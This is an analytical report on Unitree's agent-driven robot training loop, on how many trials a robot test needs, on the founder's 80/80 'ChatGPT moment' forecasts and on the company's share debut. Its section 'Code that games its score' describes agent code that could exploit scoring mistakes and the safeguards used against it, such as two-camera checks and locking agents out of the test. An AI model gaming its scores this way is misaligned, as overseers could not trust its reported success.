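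Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on jobs such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, sorting pins into a box with 4-millimetre holes and cutting a cable tie. In these tests, a robot passed if it succeeded within eight retries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a robot that succeeded on little more than 40% of its tries would reach 99%. The tries aren't independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong. The researchers argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill, but a factory would still have to pay for the extra time that retries take.

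Adding robots sped up the work, but not in proportion to their number. The agents took about five hours to master the block task with one robot and about two hours with eight, so the larger group used about 16 robot-hours instead of five. Its agents spent more time reading one another's results while the robots stood idle, and token use rose faster than the time fell. Thousands of humanoids training together, as Wang imagines, would need a much better way to divide the work.

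Some evidence also supports Wang's idea of keeping skills. After the pin task, the agents wrote down what they had learned, and these notes helped later agents learn to seat a graphics card in a computer. ASPIRE, another system that Li and colleagues describe, saves successful repairs to its robot programs in a library. Adding the library and a detailed record of each attempt raised average success on the LIBERO-PRO benchmark from 14% to 62%. The library's share of that gain is unclear because the figure covers both additions.

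These agents ran on models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and newer ones have since come out. In October, Wang described two experiments at Unitree with GPT-6 Astra, neither of which involved any training. In one, a robot painted a picture from a written prompt, changing paints and washing its brushes. In the other, a robot recognised the position on a Go board and put stones in the right places. Wang gave no success rates. He said the model planned and navigated well but still made mistakes when handling objects, especially in precise assembly.

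### How many attempts does a test need?

Suppose that a coding agent changes some training code and that the robot's true success rate rises from 80% to 85%. The agent can't see the true rates. It sees only how many attempts succeed, and a worse version can win a short contest by luck. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

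The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 80% and 85%, n is about 900. The table assumes each attempt takes two minutes, including the time to put everything back.

| Change in success rate | Attempts per version | Time on one robot | Time on 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 1.2 hours | 2 minutes |
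| 80% to 85% | 900 | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| 98% to 99% | 2,300 | 77 hours | 46 minutes |

Large early gains need little testing to confirm, which helps explain how agents can take a laboratory task from failure to success in an afternoon. The last few percentage points of success rate, which determine whether a factory can leave a robot unsupervised, need much more. One robot would have to run for more than six days without a break to compare a version that succeeds 98% of the time with one that succeeds 99% of the time.

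This is the best argument for running the loop at a company that makes robots. *股价反弹超60%，宇树能否撑起增长预期？* (张, 2026) reports that on 28 October a Unitree subsidiary announced plans to invest 20 million yuan in a Hangzhou test centre that already houses more than 130 robots. If all of them could work on one task, they would finish 900 attempts in about 15 minutes.

However, a hundred robots will have different joint wear and slightly different camera angles, so a version could do well because it happened to run on better machines. Engineers can avoid this by running both versions on every robot. To learn about generalisation, they would also need to put robots in different rooms.

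Agents also create a problem by trying so many ideas. If an agent tests 20 useless changes separately at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks like a real improvement. A system that keeps whichever versions score well will keep some that were only lucky, unless it retests them.

### Why simulation can't replace the robots

A simulator can measure success quickly because it runs thousands of attempts in minutes, but the results may not hold on real robots. In *ENPIRE*, all three coding agents learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation, and two reached 95% success in about two hours. When the agents used the same method of writing and refining control programs on real robots, two of the three failed. Friction and the block's movements varied between attempts and between machines in ways the simulator did not include.

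Agents can set up much of the simulation, but the results still need checking on real robots. In *HARBOR* (2026), agents installed the software, built the tasks, wrote the reward functions and trained the robots. They scored 88.5% to 100% on four tasks in one widely used simulator, including stacking three cubes. The researchers then tested all four tasks on real robots, using what virtual robots had learned in different simulators.

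Engineers can make a simulator more realistic by correcting it with recordings from real machines. *HARBOR* searched for the physical settings that best reproduced such recordings, then used human feedback to adjust the range of object weights and starting positions. But somebody has to make those recordings, and a new material or gripper may require new ones.

Walking and running should suit the loop better than handling objects. The main contact is between the feet and the floor, and DrEureka's robots already walked without further practice. Unitree has long experience in this area, so its first results may well be new movements. These would make good exhibits but would be little evidence that the loop can produce a robot that assembles parts.

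### Code that games its score

An agent that keeps whichever code scores best will also keep code that exploits a mistake in the scoring. For example, from one camera, a strap behind the head of a cable tie can look as though it passes through the head, and a robot could get a full score by leaving it there. The scoring program in *ENPIRE* therefore checks the tie from two directions. For the pins, it combines the camera image with the gripper's height and the force on the gripper.

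General-purpose AI judges are much less reliable than programs written for one task. On FailBench, which tests whether AI models can tell if a robot succeeded, the best of 13 models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, according to Li and colleagues. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge recognises.

Suppose a judge correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. A robot with a true success rate of 80% will appear to succeed 66% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% will appear to succeed 69% of the time. The gap shrinks from five points to less than three, so confirming it takes about 4,700 attempts for each version instead of 900, or nearly 160 hours on one robot. A poor judge therefore makes the shortage of robot time much worse, even if no code exploits its mistakes.

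Scoring rules can also fail attempts that followed the instruction. In about a quarter of the failed attempts that *OpenRUA* analysed, the rule contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had left out. An agent that learns from such scores may get better at satisfying the rule without getting better at the job. *From Digital to Physical* (2026), a study of agents that develop complete robot policies, similarly warns against mistaking higher reward scores for physical competence.

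One protection is to prevent the agents from changing the test, as *ENPIRE* does with its scoring program once the automatic stage begins. Wang's plan to have people share the scoring is also sensible, since a person can see at once that a cup has landed upside down. But watching all 900 attempts would take someone 30 hours, however many robots ran at the same time. People would have to check a sample and concentrate on cases where the AI judge's verdict was uncertain or the score had suddenly jumped.

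### Wear, safety and the work left to people

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, lists practical problems of learning on hardware that software agents don't face when they rerun a failed program. Someone or something has to reset the scene after each attempt, parts break, and a mistake can injure a person nearby.

*ENPIRE* handles the danger by confining each robot to a safe region. If an arm leaves the region, the attempt counts as a failure and the system resets. This is easier with an arm fixed to a table than with a humanoid, which may fall over if it stops. Comparing a version that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 85% of the time would take about 1,800 attempts, so a humanoid that fell once in every hundred attempts would fall about 18 times. Harnesses and padded floors would reduce the damage, but they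 would make the test less like ordinary work.

People also have to supply the tools that an AI uses. According to *SimEX* (2026), programs that an AI writes in one pass often depend on functions engineers designed for recognising objects, planning movements and grasping. A person also decides which task is worth learning, how much force is safe and when a robot is ready for a customer.

Xiao and colleagues describe the human effort as one-time, which is true for a single task, but each new task needs new ways to recognise success and put things back. Wang complained that engineers have to retrain robots for every new job. A loop of this kind would reduce the work of each retraining, which could be very useful to a workshop that changes its products every month. It would not by itself produce a robot that can do an unfamiliar job, because the agent optimises only for success at the current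 task.

To improve generalisation, the agents would have to work on a general model and score it on objects and rooms they had not used for training. Resetting a pin box takes a few programmed movements, but it is much harder to automate making a different kitchen untidy in a different way each time and then judging whether the robot has cleaned it.

### Is it really self-evolution?

Wang said it was worthwhile to pursue "even enabling robots to evolve themselves", according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). This could mean that a system improves a robot's performance while its own method stays the same, or that it also improves the method, so that later gains come more easily. Researchers call only the second recursive self-improvement.

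Zhou and colleagues found no robot system that had demonstrated it. As strong evidence, they ask that the revised method produce better results than the old one across several tasks, starting from the same robot, experience and budget, and that an evaluator outside the system confirm this. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested one agent in simulation. The agent got better across tasks and adopted one change to its own method, but repeated runs didn't establish that the change helped.

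By this standard, Wang's main reason for optimism counts against using the name. If the loop gets better because OpenAI releases a stronger model, the improvement comes from outside the robot. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, and adds that a robot doesn't get better at editing a training program by learning to grasp more reliably. Buyers have little reason to care where the improvement comes from, but it matters for forecasts. A process that improves itself could accelerate without outside help, while Unitree's loop would advance at the pace of the models it uses and the tests it can run.

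### What Unitree has shown since August

On 22 October, at its own conference in Hangzhou, Unitree presented the loop again and said it was still developing V1.0. 企业家杂志 notes that the company has mainly disclosed its technical thinking. The system's training efficiency, ability to transfer skills and success rate in real settings remain unproven.

Unitree's other releases don't fill the gap, because they aren't presented as products of the loop. UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, the model it published in September, has six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was trained on about 2,500 hours of real-robot data, according to 张. An earlier model, UnifoLM-X1-0, has assembled joint motors in a pilot at Unitree's factory.

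The factory pilot would be a good place to test this. Unitree could give its engineers and its coding agent the same new assembly job, then publish how many hours of human work and robot time each needed to reach the same success rate. If the agent needed even slightly fewer hours, that would be better evidence than another demonstration, provided the count included the time people spent preparing the test.

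## What would count as a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, and when is it expected?

Wang defines the "ChatGPT moment" as the point when a robot can complete about 80% of the tasks people give it by voice or text in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. A robot could meet that standard while completing only 64% of tasks overall, and Wang has not specified the tasks or how much help the robot may have. In August 2026 he said the moment was two to three years away at the earliest, and in October he said one or two. In November he called 2027 a very likely tipping point. Galbot's Wang He expects the moment in 2028, while some sceptics think useful humanoids are a decade or more away. Even after a breakthrough, mass adoption would take years, because companies would still have to build the robots.

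### From one threshold to two

China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) traces the phrase "ChatGPT moment" to "iPhone moment", which Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang applied to ChatGPT in 2023. "ChatGPT moment" usually means the point when a technology goes from concept to widespread adoption. Wang uses it to mean a level of ability that he expects to set off that adoption.

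He gave a figure for that ability on 5 November 2025, at the Hongqiao economic forum in Shanghai. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, he said a robot in an unfamiliar everyday setting should complete about 80% of the tasks it is given by voice or text, such as fetching a glass of water or taking something to a journalist. The robot should never have trained in that place or seen those objects before. He called this a simple idea that might not be accurate.

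By August 2026 Wang had added a second threshold, the share of unfamiliar settings in which the robot must meet the first. 雷峰网's transcript of the keynote includes both numbers, but some reporters mentioned only one. According to 吴 and colleagues, he wants the robot to do 80% of everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment or home, which is stricter. But Wang repeated the version with both thresholds in Hangzhou on 24 September, according to the news agency Cailian Press, so it is probably the one he means.

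The second threshold makes the test easier because it allows a robot to fail in one home out of five, whereas the original wording required it to work wherever someone put it.

Wang's wording in November 2025 was also ambiguous, and he has not clarified it. He spoke first of completing 80% of tasks and then of an 80% success rate. A robot that did 80 out of 100 household jobs perfectly and couldn't do the other 20 would score 80%, but so would one that attempted all 100 and failed at each of them one time in five. Only the first robot would have jobs it could be relied on to do, and its owner would soon learn which they were.

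### What the two numbers leave open

Suppose that a robot just meets the criterion, and that r is its success rate in the remaining 20% of settings. Its overall success rate is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × r = 0.64 + 0.2r.

If the robot completes no tasks in the difficult settings, its overall completion rate is 64%. If it does half as well there as elsewhere, the rate is 72%. A robot that completes 79% of tasks in every home therefore fails the test, while one that completes 80% in four homes and none in a fifth passes, even though the first is plainly better.

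The choice of tasks matters more than the arithmetic. Fetching water, carrying a parcel and picking up laundry are easier than peeling a potato or changing a duvet cover. The best models may already be close on a short list of easy jobs, judging by π0.7's results, but they would probably do much worse on a list that residents wrote.

Wang also hasn't set a time limit or ruled out remote control, so a robot would count as completing the task even if it took 40 minutes to clear a table or a remote operator steered it through the hard part. He hasn't said whether a robot succeeds if it brings the water but breaks a vase on the way.

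### A test that would settle it

An independent laboratory could remove most of this doubt. It would choose 100 homes at random from a list of volunteers only after Unitree had handed over a finished model, so that nobody could record training data in those homes. The residents of each home would write down 20 jobs they wanted done.

The laboratory would exclude any job that an ordinary adult couldn't do without training. This rule comes from Wang He of Galbot, who defines the "ChatGPT moment" that way.

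The robot would have three times as long as a person needs, and could retry within that time. Breaking something or receiving any human help, including remote control, would count as a failure. A home would count as a success if the robot completed at least 16 of its 20 jobs.

Luck would affect the result. If a robot had an 80% chance of completing each job, independently of the others, it would complete at least 16 of 20 in only 63% of homes. To pass in 80% of homes, it would need about an 84% chance on each job. A robot that passes in exactly 80% of all homes would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing in 87 or more of the 100 homes tested, so the laboratory should require at least 87 before declaring that the true share is above 80%.

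At ten minutes per attempt, the 2,000 attempts would take one robot about 333 hours, or ten robots about 33 hours each. Unitree could afford this, since Wang says in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) that deploying 10,000 robots for testing and evaluation would be "entirely manageable" in cost and technology.

### Would a robot that fails one task in five sell?

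ChatGPT sold well although its answers were often wrong. A bad answer usually wastes only a few seconds, and the user can easily ask again, but a robot's mistake can leave a physical mess, such as a spill on the carpet.

Suppose that a job takes a person m minutes and that each failure costs c minutes of clearing up, after which the person still has to do the job. A robot with success rate p saves time on average if

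p × m > (1 − p) × c.

At an 80% success rate, a robot saves time on average only if dealing with a failure takes less than four times as long as the job itself. For a five-minute job, that limit is 20 minutes, and at 64% it falls to about nine. Picking up a dropped towel takes far less time than either limit, but dealing with a glass of water spilled over a laptop takes more. If the owner has to stand and watch for the whole five minutes in case something goes wrong, the robot saves no time.

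An unreliable robot may be more useful to somebody who can't do the job at all than to somebody who can. A person who can't get out of bed may value a robot that brings water four times out of five, but would also find it harder to deal with the glass it breaks the fifth time.

Slowness also makes robots less useful to a business. According to 吴 and colleagues, Gao Jiyang of Galaxea told the Beijing forum that robots work at about 70% to 80% of a person's efficiency. If his figure covers only speed, a robot at 75% that fails one task in five produces about 60% as much as a person, before anyone corrects the failures. It could still be worth buying if it were cheap and worked nights.

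A robot that barely meets the 80/80 criterion would therefore probably sell to enthusiasts, some disabled people and businesses with staff nearby. Most households would want one that fails much less often, or at least detects when it is about to fail and stops.

### What Wang has forecast, and when

The table lists the dates separately from what Wang was predicting. The August 2025 forecast comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez, the February one from TechNode, the July one from Shaanxi Daily and the one for 4 November 2026 from National Business Daily.

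| Date | Occasion | What he was forecasting | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | The breakthrough | Within five years at the latest |
| 5 November 2025 | Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | A laboratory somewhere reaches 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar setting | He hoped for 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2026 | Remarks to the press | Large-scale commercial adoption | Three to five years, a decade at most |
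| 22 July 2026 | Digital Silk Road forum, Xi'an | The "ChatGPT moment" | Two to three years at the fastest |
| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | The 80/80 criterion | Two to three years, or five to ten |
| 24 September 2026 | Digital trade fair, Hangzhou | The 80/80 criterion | The next few years |
| 12 October 2026 | Industrial fair, Shanghai | The tipping point | One or two years, if fast |
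| 22 October 2026 | Unitree's own conference, Hangzhou | The "ChatGPT moment" | One to two years, or two to three |
| 4 November 2026 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | A tipping point for the industry or its models | Very likely 2027 |
| 5 November 2026 | Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | A good solution to the last few millimetres of error | One to two years |

Wang's most optimistic date for the "ChatGPT moment" moved later and then earlier again within a year. In November 2025, he hoped it would come in 2026 or 2027. In August 2026, he put it between August 2028 and August 2029 even if progress was fast. By November 2026, he was back to 2027.

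Quiroz-Gutierrez saw the August speech as a retreat from the year before, and Wang's slow case did go from five years to as many as ten. But Wang had already given two to three years as his fast case in Xi'an, four weeks before Unitree's shares began trading. Either he added the slow case in Beijing, or the reports from Xi'an left it out.

The event he was forecasting also changed. In November 2025 he wanted one laboratory, his own or another, to get the result. In August 2026 he asked when general-purpose robots would enter people's lives and homes, and answered with the timeframes and then the 80/80 criterion, though a laboratory could meet that criterion years before the robot went on sale.

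The February forecast is the only one in the table that is clearly about adoption, and it doesn't fit well with August's. In February 2026, Wang expected large-scale adoption by February 2036 at the latest. If the breakthrough took ten years from August, it would come six months after that. Either he expected companies to adopt robots in large numbers before the robots could generalise, or he had become more pessimistic by the summer.

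Wang has also said that such dates depend partly on chance. In November 2025 he told the Hongqiao forum that AI research still depended largely on probability, and that some teams succeeded because they were lucky. He made a similar point about randomness in his July speech. A wide range, such as August's two to ten years, fits this view better than a single year does.

### Why he shortened the estimate in October

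Wang gave his reasons at the industrial fair in Shanghai on 12 October. He cited Unitree's own tests of GPT-6 and the pace of AI, with major updates every month or two, and said that people in robotics had learned a great deal from GPT-6. 黄 quotes him as saying that GPT-7, which he expected in 2027, might lead directly to a breakthrough in embodied intelligence.

TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’ in the next one to two* presented this possibility as a certainty, with a headline stating that GPT-7 would power the breakthrough. OpenAI had not released the model Wang was discussing, and he gave no success rates for his tests of the existing one. Galbot's simulated trials of GPT-6 Astra support his optimism better than anything he presented.

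He also blamed himself for "not believing in AI enough", in China Daily's translation, and called this his worst error in roughly ten years. Ten days later he said the same of almost everybody in the world, himself included.

Wang has, if anything, been too optimistic on this question, so his record isn't a reason to shorten his estimates. In November 2025 he hoped for 80% in 2026 or 2027, and at the same forum he said robot models were progressing a little more slowly than people had expected. A year later he still described generalisation as one of the hardest problems, although his earlier hope could still come true in 2027.

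The founder's confession makes more sense as a comment on how he ran Unitree. The company got a big budget for AI models only with its share sale. A founder who had believed in AI sooner would have spent that kind of money sooner, if he could have raised it.

Wang also gave two timetables in the October speech. He said the tipping point might come within a year or two, and that generalisation and efficiency would very probably reach the level needed for large-scale use in "the next few years". Since the 80/80 criterion measures generalisation, the first date looks like his best case and the second like what he expects. According to 黄, on 22 October he gave a wider range, one to two or two to three years, and still named alignment between model and robot as the central challenge.

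At Wuzhen, Wang said 2027 would very probably be a tipping point for the robot industry or for robot models. This forecast is the boldest and the hardest to check. He may have meant the 80/80 criterion, but the release of one impressive model would also fit his words.

### What a better language model can fix

On 5 November 2026, Wang said that a robot using the best multimodal models succeeds nearly 100% of the time when it plans and carries out a grasp of a fairly large object. The rate falls with small machine parts because the hand can still end up several millimetres off, even though the model has understood the task. The financial news outlet Yicai reports that Wang thinks mostly engineering and sales will remain once this error is gone.

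A simple model shows how far better understanding can take a robot. Say that it completes a task only if it chooses the right actions and then carries them out accurately:

P(success) = P(right plan) × P(accurate execution | right plan).

If the two probabilities are 80% and 75%, the robot succeeds 60% of the time. A perfect planner would raise that to 75%, which is still below Wang's threshold.

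Longer tasks require much more reliable hands. If a task involves n grasps or placements, each with an independent chance q of success, then q must be at least 0.8^(1/n) for the robot to finish 80% of its tasks, even with perfect planning. That is 80% for one grasp, about 96% for five, and about 98% for ten.

Better models should help most with planning. They can work out what "tidy up for my mother's visit" means, recognise an unfamiliar brand of kettle and decide what to do when the cupboard is full. They can also write some of the robot's control code. These abilities are directly relevant to new settings, where Wang's criterion is hardest to meet with a model trained in one room.

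But a language model can't sense whether a glass is slipping or tighten a loose joint. According to 胡, on the day Wang shortened his forecast, he told the Shanghai audience that real-robot data was still crucial for the last few centimetres and for raising success rates. OpenAI would need to obtain such data, or robot makers would have to add it, before GPT-7 could solve that part of the problem.

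Delay is another limit. Wang would put the computing for movement on the robot and leave decisions and large-scale deployments to remote data centres. At the same event, Sharpa's Xiang Shaoqing said the computing should be as close to the robot as possible because the robot deals with the physical world in real time. Xiang admitted that today's onboard chips aren't powerful enough, so robots will do their "thinking" remotely for now. GPT-6 Astra's long pauses show that a more capable model isn't necessarily faster.

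However, a clever robot can make up for clumsy hands by looking again, trying from another side or choosing a cup with a handle. Better models might be enough to reach 80% on household jobs with large, sturdy objects and no hurry, even without solving the millimetre problem. They are much less likely to be enough for assembling machine parts.

So GPT-7 could help a robot meet a lenient version of the criterion in 2027 or 2028, but it is unlikely to solve embodied intelligence as a whole.

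### From breakthrough to mass adoption

ChatGPT could spread within weeks because anyone with a web browser could use it, but a robot maker has to find motors, gearboxes and batteries for every new user, and then find people to repair the robot.

Wang made this distinction at the APEC business summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China.com, he said that robots might soon work in ordinary homes, but that an AI breakthrough would put enormous strain on production, reliability and after-sales service. Demand could jump from tens of thousands of robots to millions or tens of millions. He also expected computing power and safety to become bigger problems.

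Five million humanoids a year is about 100 times as many as Counterpoint expects makers worldwide to ship in 2026. If shipments doubled every year, they would reach that level in six to seven years, by about 2033. If they quadrupled every year, roughly the pace of early 2026, they would reach it in a little over three years, by about 2030. So even with a breakthrough in 2027, most people who wanted a robot would have to wait.

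Adoption could also begin before the breakthrough. Wang expects robots to spread first in commercial services such as shops, then in industry and last in homes, according to 证券时报. An ice-cream shop doesn't need a robot that copes with 80% of unfamiliar settings, because the robot will work in only one shop. Sharpa has already used a robot to make ice cream at a Dairy Queen in Shanghai, and 胡 reports that the company plans to deploy 30,000 in restaurants, shops and hotels.

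Sharpa wants its customers to collect a little data and train the robot briefly before using it. If this becomes cheap enough, a business with ten regular tasks won't need a robot that generalises much. Wang may put homes last because a family could ask for something different every day, which requires more generalisation.

### Other people's dates

Forecasts about humanoids often seem to disagree when they are about different things. Of those below, only Wang He's is about a "ChatGPT moment".

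| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wang He, Galbot | 70% to 80% success on new tasks, and training simple enough for non-experts | 2028 |
| Gao Jiyang, Galaxea | Training a robot for a long task takes one hour, down from about ten | 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 humanoids shipped a year in China | 2030 |
| Zhang Guibing, Chery's robotics arm | Humanoids mature enough for faster adoption | In about a decade |
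| Rodney Brooks | Profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | After 2035 |

Wang He's definition is better than Wang Xingxing's because it limits the tasks to those people can do without special learning. It also requires that someone without technical skills be able to train the robot to work reliably in a particular place. This second requirement addresses the buyer's problem, since 70% to 80% is only the starting point. 吴 and colleagues report that Wang He bases his date on larger data sets, more computing power and better methods for further training a robot after its general training.

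The first half of his forecast looks plausible given π0.7's results on unfamiliar tasks, although the robots in those tests weren't humanoids. The second half is harder to judge because he gave no figure for "high" success or for the amount of training.

Gao's estimate is the easiest to check. He thinks of generalisation in terms of how long a robot takes to train, much as an employer thinks about a new worker, and he said the industry hoped to cut ten hours of training to one within a year. He pointed out that more than 100 open-source base models had appeared in 18 months, with a marked improvement about every three months. Both men, like Wang Xingxing, sell robots and benefit if customers expect rapid progress.

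Banks mostly forecast sales, and those forecasts are little help in predicting when robots will generalise. City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* cites an older Morgan Stanley forecast of more than a billion humanoids in use by 2050, 302.3 million of them in China. To reach the Chinese figure from 446,000 shipments in 2030, sales there would have to grow by nearly 30% a year for twenty years, even if no robot wore out. That growth would be possible whether the breakthrough came in 2027 or 2035. JPMorgan uses a date for the breakthrough, but took it partly from Wang.

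Brooks's forecast is about dexterity, so it doesn't directly contradict Wang's. By 2028, a robot could fetch water, carry parcels and pick up towels in most homes, meeting an easy version of the 80/80 criterion, and still be too clumsy for the work Brooks has in mind. The two men would clearly disagree only if the tasks included handling buttons, keys and shoelaces.

Wang Jian, who directs the research institute Zhejiang Lab, was more cautious than Wang Xingxing at the same Shanghai event. He said embodied intelligence was at an early stage and robots had not yet settled into a mature form. He also told manufacturers that the industrial data robots need was locked in their "drawers", and urged them to share it. A new language model won't make that data available, so he expects the two fields to have great difficulty coming together until companies share it.

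## Why did the shares rise 460%, and why did the cautions come a day later?

Unitree's shares rose 460% on 19 August 2026 mostly because of how Shanghai sells new shares. Regulators keep offer prices low, only a small part of the company trades at first, and investors who got nothing in the offer rush to buy when trading opens. The memory-chip maker CXMT had risen by about as much in July. Wang gave his speech the next morning because the listing fell in the same week as a conference with fixed dates, and he had already made most of his points before. Any other motive can only be inferred. The shares fell 18.7% on the day of the speech, but most of that drop came before the earliest known news report of the speech. They fell to about 405 yuan by mid-October and then gained 72% in nine trading days.

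### What the first buyers paid and gained

Unitree sold 40.45 million new shares, or 10% of the company after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each. This raised about 6.1 billion yuan and valued the company at 61 billion. That was 36 times its sales in 2025 and 219 times its earnings, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026). The average for Chinese makers of general equipment was about 39 times earnings.

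The price-to-earnings ratio of 219 makes the offer look more expensive than it was, because it uses Unitree's 2025 net profit of 278 million yuan, which the one-off charge for employees' shares had roughly halved. Based on the adjusted profit of 591 million yuan, the offer price was about 103 times earnings, which is still very high for a manufacturer.

The shares opened at 1,100 yuan, 629% above the offer price. They then fell as low as 800 yuan and closed at 845, according to 金融界's *宇树科技上市次日市值蒸发639亿元* (2026). At that price the company was worth about 200 times its 2025 sales.

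Unitree ended its first day of trading worth 341.8 billion yuan, or $50.7 billion, according to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*. Some reports gave its value as $66 billion, and Gordon put that figure in the same headline as the 460% rise. The $66 billion comes from the opening price, which briefly valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan. A 460% rise from the offer valuation of about $9 billion gives about $51 billion, which matches the closing value. Even at the close, Unitree was worth more than Figure AI, which investors valued at $39 billion in September 2025.

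Together, the people and institutions that bought at the offer price had gained

40.45 million × (845 − 150.80) ≈ 28.1 billion yuan

on paper by the end of the day. That is more than four times what Unitree raised, and over 190 times what it spent on research in 2025. Had the company been able to sell the same shares at 845 yuan, it would have received 34 billion yuan.

But nobody could have turned the full 28 billion into cash, because holders of about 10.4 million of the new shares couldn't trade them yet, and a rush to sell the rest would have pushed the price down. A small investor who won the standard lot of 500 shares had gained about 347,000 yuan at the close.

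### Why new shares jump in Shanghai

Large first-day gains are normal in China. Over the past three years, new shares there rose by an average of 226% on their first day, according to The Next Web's *Unitree shares fall 45% from their debut peak, wiping out $30bn* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. CXMT gained 460% on 27 July according to Gordon, or 466% according to The Next Web. On 18 August, the day before Unitree listed, the laser maker Precilasers rose more than 500% in early trading.

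The offer price helps explain the gains. Chinese exchanges guide the pricing of new shares, which limits how far bankers can raise a price to meet demand. Gordon says regulators want to protect small investors from overpaying for a company that later disappoints. The organisers of Unitree's offering excluded the highest bids from institutions. The remaining bids were still for 2,761 times the number of shares initially set aside for institutions, according to China Daily.

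The price was low only relative to that demand. Xu Guangtan, an analyst at the brokerage China Securities, told China Daily that it was far above what the market had expected, and the economist Pan Helin thought it was already too high. Even a price that is high for a company with Unitree's profits can leave the large majority of would-be buyers without shares.

Small investors applied for shares through 9.78 million accounts, a record for the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. They asked for more than 8,000 times the shares available to them, so almost everyone who wanted shares had to buy them after trading opened.

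At first, investors could trade only 30.09 million of Unitree's 404.46 million shares, or 7.44% (Ma, 2026, *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*). Those shares were worth about 25 billion yuan at the closing price, so trading in a small fraction of the company set its valuation of 342 billion yuan. Huang Lichong, who runs an investment firm, told 金融界 that a small supply of tradable shares makes the price more volatile without making the business more valuable.

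Other rules did little to limit the price. The STAR Market sets no daily price limit during a new share's first five trading days. China also restricts short-selling, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Investors who thought 1,100 yuan was absurd could therefore decline to buy, but they had little chance to bet on a fall.

New listings are also scarce. Only 21 companies went public in Shanghai in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 104 in Hong Kong. Mainland investors who wanted to buy shares in a humanoid maker, not just in a parts supplier, could choose only Unitree.

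Some fund managers suspect something worse than scarcity. Abraham Zhang, who chairs the venture capital firm China Europe Capital, told Reuters that the debut was driven by a wish to push the shares up and sell them to small investors. Shares equal to 85% of those available changed hands that day, which fits his account but also fits the simpler explanation that thousands of people who had won shares sold them at a large profit as soon as they could.

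### How far the jump measures belief in robots

The recent average first-day gain of 226% would have taken Unitree's shares from 150.80 yuan to about 492. They closed 72% above that. The comparison is crude because first-day gains vary widely, but it suggests that much of the rise was typical of a new listing. The rest could reflect enthusiasm for robots or the fame of a company that most of China had seen on television, although CXMT, which doesn't make robots, rose just as much.

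Other robot companies' shares fell heavily on 19 August, which suggests that investors had not become more hopeful about robots in general. In Hong Kong, UBTECH lost more than 10%, according to National Business Daily. On the mainland, an index of companies connected with humanoids was down more than 6% by midday, Yicai reports. Swancor, a materials company that had moved into humanoids, had gained 10% the day before and was now down more than 18%.

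Much of this was due to a bad day for the whole market. The STAR 50, an index of the board's largest companies, fell 6.89%, and more than 5,000 shares declined across the mainland exchanges, according to 中金在线's *A股收评* (2026). American technology shares had dropped overnight, and long-term interest rates were at their highest in years. Still, on the day their industry's best-known firm rose 460%, robot companies did no better than other technology companies, and some did much worse.

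Substitutes for Unitree's shares lost their appeal once investors could buy the company itself, according to an analysis carried by 虎嗅. Before the listing, investors who wanted a share in humanoid robots had bought anything connected with Unitree, the leading company. Investors had also pushed the sector up by more than 7% earlier in August in anticipation of the listing and the conference, and some now sold. National Business Daily suggests that Unitree drew money away from its rivals, but that can't explain much because, as the 虎嗅 analysis points out, trading in Unitree came to about 23 billion yuan, or 1% of the day's total.

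Professional valuations were far below the closing price. The bank Nomura began covering Unitree on listing day with a "buy" rating but a target of 370 yuan, less than half of what buyers were paying that afternoon. With that target, the rating makes sense only for investors who could get the shares for much less, as those who received them in the offer had. Nomura based its target on 25 times Unitree's forecast sales for 2027, which implies sales of about 6 billion yuan. Even this lower valuation therefore assumes that the company will more than triple its 2025 revenue in two years.

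The offer is better evidence of long-term belief. Its buyers included China's national social security fund and DeepSeek, the AI company from Unitree's home city, which bought 141 million yuan of shares and is working with Unitree on robot models. But they paid 150.80 yuan a share, which valued Unitree at 61 billion yuan. Their purchases show confidence in the company at that valuation, but not necessarily at 342 billion yuan.

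Dong Baozhen, who chairs a Beijing asset manager, said of the offer price and the first-day price that "either one of them must be wrong", and he blamed the first-day price. Later trading partly supports his view. The shares lost more than half their value, but no recorded close through October was near the offer price of 150.80 yuan, so the offer price looks too low as well.

### Did the speech bring the shares down?

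Unitree's shares closed at 687 yuan on 20 August, down 18.7%. Caixin's *Unitree Shares Decline as Founder Flags Limits of Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that the shares plunged after Wang warned that his robots were not ready for large-scale factory work. The order of events that morning suggests that his warning did not cause most of the fall.

The shares opened at 790 yuan, down 6.5%. At 9:52, *上市第二日，宇树科技一度大跌17%* (杜, 2026) reported that they had fallen as much as 17% before recovering slightly to a loss of 14.2%. Yicai published the earliest known report of the speech, a brief, at 10:04. News of Wang's speech could therefore have contributed to the later slide from about 725 yuan to 687, but not to the first, larger drop.

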